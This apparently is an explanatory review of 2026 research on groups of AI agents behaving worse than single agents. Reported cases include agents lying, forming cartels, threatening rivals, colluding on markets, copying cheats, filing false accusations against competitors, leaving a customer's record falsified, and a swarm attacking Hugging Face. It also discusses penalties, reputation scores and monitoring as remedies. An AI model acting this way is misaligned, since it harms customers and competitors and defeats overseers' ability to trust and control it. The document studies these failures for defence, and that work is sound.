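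After Anthropic trained Claude to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated contest between vending businesses. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. This is good evidence for the technical remedy of changing how agents are trained, but agents without this training may be easier to exploit.

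### Good agents in a bad company

Even agents with a common goal and good training can form a group that behaves worse than any of them would alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. Ten tasks were requests for business advice, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits, which Countrywide Financial had once done through discriminatory lending. AI judges scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

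Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents gave better business advice than single agents did, but it was less ethical. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found a gap.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of labour, because each specialist considered a narrow part of the problem and lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, whereas an agent working alone has no colleagues to work around its refusal. Simple review steps didn't close the gap. They don't claim that every model shows this gap. Developers might be able to train agents to pass on ethical limits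 when they delegate work.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, got a similar result with a simulated company in *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (2026). An important customer had suffered an outage long enough to require a credit and a review. Five agents handled operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance, and each saw different records. The finance agent described the cause vaguely. The engineering agent relied on that description and left the cause out, and the operations agent updated the work order from the engineering agent's version. In about the fifth round, all five received decisive evidence of what had happened, but none corrected the record. The billing system ended up showing the outage clock as stopped, so it never triggered the customer's credit. A single agent in the same scenario did not make this mistake.

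Krishnan doesn't say how many runs he did, and he chose this scenario after trying several in which the team stuck to the truth. His test shows that the failure can happen, but not that it is common. He found that the scenario became too easy when every agent could see the same lasting memo, when role descriptions mentioned integrity, or when prompts told agents to revise outdated explanations. A company that wants accurate records could start with those three changes.

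### Reminders and penalties

After the attack on Hugging Face, Krishnan turned to whistleblowing and "civic reminders" in *How to control an agent swarm* (2026). He also explained why he had become more sympathetic to describing agents in human terms, which he now considers a short way to convey what they can and can't do. He showed that the same events fit many stories, in which the agents could be students sitting an exam without knowing how it will be marked, extremely gullible people with no memories, or an ant colony following traces left by earlier ants.

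Comparing AI agents to students, gullible people or ants is useful if the comparisons suggest different remedies, because people can test a remedy without settling which comparison is right. If agents are like students, they need to know what the examiner will check. If they are like gullible people, they need a way to verify who is giving them instructions. If they are like ants, clearing away the traces they leave for each other should stop them, but OpenAI did that by accident in July, and a new message board appeared within a day.

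Whether a reminder works may depend on what agents gain by ignoring it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents act as firms and repeatedly decide how much of several products to make. Making more of a product lowered its price. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in different products.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, software checked market results against a public set of rules, imposed penalties and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with enforced penalties. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

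All three conditions used the same models, so an institution can greatly reduce collusion without retraining them. However, the team was testing its own framework, and the software looked for collusion in the same kind of market data that the team used to measure it. The prices customers paid would be a more independent measure.

A mention of integrity helped in Krishnan's company while a ban failed in this market, perhaps because the company's agents had nothing obvious to gain from a false record, whereas the firms were pursuing profit and collusion is profitable. Reminders may be enough when agents have lost sight of a rule, and penalties may be needed only when agents gain by breaking it. Vaid's coding agents fit this pattern, since a teammate's warning did much less to prevent cheating when the system had accepted the cheat the agents had seen. Krishnan could test this by offering his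 agents a bonus for avoiding customer credits and seeing whether the reminders still work.

Whether whistleblowing works also depends on how others respond to it. In the Google DeepMind swarm, about a quarter of the agents objected to cheating, but the others carried on. A reader pointed out in a discussion of *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* that nobody monitored the complaint box.

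### When agents abuse the rules

If reports have consequences, agents can use them against each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings in which agents competed to advertise products, answer users' requests or catch fish from a shared lake. Every agent had instructions to follow rules, such as not making deceptive claims, and could report others for breaking them. At first, any report immediately removed the accused agent.

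In the main experiment, all the agents ran versions of one model. Ye and Steinhardt had further trained half of them on harmful material unrelated to these settings, such as bad medical advice, and the other half on sound versions of the same material. The agents trained on harmful material broke more rules. In the advertising and chatbot settings, they also filed false reports against competitors, which nobody had trained them to do, and well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing a greedy competitor left more fish for everyone else.

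Ye and Steinhardt then kept the agents the same and changed how the system handled reports. The table shows how well each method singled out rule-breakers for removal. A score of 1 means the method did no better than chance.

| What the system did with a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
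| Checked it, and removed the reporter if it was false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Checked it, and kept a score of each reporter's reliability | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters sounds fair, but it also punishes honest agents for a single mistake, and in the chatbot setting it did worse than chance. The last method instead gives each agent a reputation, which determines how much its reports count:

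reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that a check confirmed, *f* is the number it rejected, and *k* sets how severe the penalty is. A new agent starts at 2/3. With *k* = 3, an agent with nine confirmed reports and one rejected report has a reputation of 0.73. An agent with ten of each has only 0.07, because the penalty grows with each false report. If true and false reports counted equally, the second agent would keep a reputation of 0.52 and could go on making false accusations.

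This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. But it mainly sorts agents, and the scores don't show whether a bad agent behaves better once it knows about the penalties. The simulated agents couldn't return under a new name after being removed. On an open platform, an owner might start another copy, so a reputation would have to be tied to the owner.

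Ye and Steinhardt's results suggest that whether agents follow rules depends partly on their training. All their agents had the same instructions, and those with worse training disobeyed more. Similarly, every town in Emergence World had a town hall, but the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. Rules can still work on agents that training has not made obedient, since penalties in the market experiment worked where a ban had failed. But penalties depend on the agents' goals, and these changed what the firms did because the firms were pursuing profit.

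An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute combines the two remedies. It calls for institutions that classify behaviour as acceptable or not, and for agents with "normative competence", the ability to detect a sanction, work out which behaviour it was for and adjust. Grok 4.1 Fast showed something like this ability when it began to follow the purchasing rule after reading about a peer's fine. Developers could test a single agent for it before relying on fines to govern a group.

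### Changing the model instead

For some failures, there is evidence on both kinds of remedy.

| Failure | Changing the rules | Changing the model or its training |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion between firms | Penalties cut severe collusion from 50% to 5.6% of runs | Cartels disappeared when Anthropic left out some of Claude's training |
| Agents that don't share what they know | Compulsory disclosure raised GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6% correct | Claude Mythos 5 groups were right about 85% of the time, other Claude groups 17% to 36% |
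| Copying a teammate's cheat | A recorded penalty cut copying from 96% to 68% | Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated |

Only the last row compares both remedies in the same set of experiments, and changing the model worked much better there. In the second row, the rule did at least as well as a newer model, probably because the agents could already use the facts and only needed a reason to mention them. Rules that only assign positions seem to have less effect. For example, giving Anthropic's game-building swarms a list of teams or a chief executive made little difference.

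The attack on Hugging Face is evidence in favour of the technical remedies. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved, so giving agents tasks they could do might have prevented most of the activity there. Break-ins also became far rarer when OpenAI restored the prompt and software of its commercial products. Krishnan accepts that these guardrails would mostly have stopped the attack, but points out that this doesn't show whether the agents "still wanted to". If they did, the problem could return wherever someone removes the guardrails, as OpenAI had done for its test.

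Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, instead wants to outlaw large swarms, because he doubts that people can keep track of more than perhaps ten agents. A size limit would reduce the damage a group can do, but it would not have covered the pairs of firms that divided the market or Krishnan's simulated company of five agents. It might not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face either, since OpenAI launched them to work separately and they formed the group themselves.

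A developer that runs copies of its own model can choose between these remedies or combine them. The operator of a marketplace where other companies' agents trade can't retrain those agents, so it can only decide which ones to admit, what they can do there and which rules to enforce.
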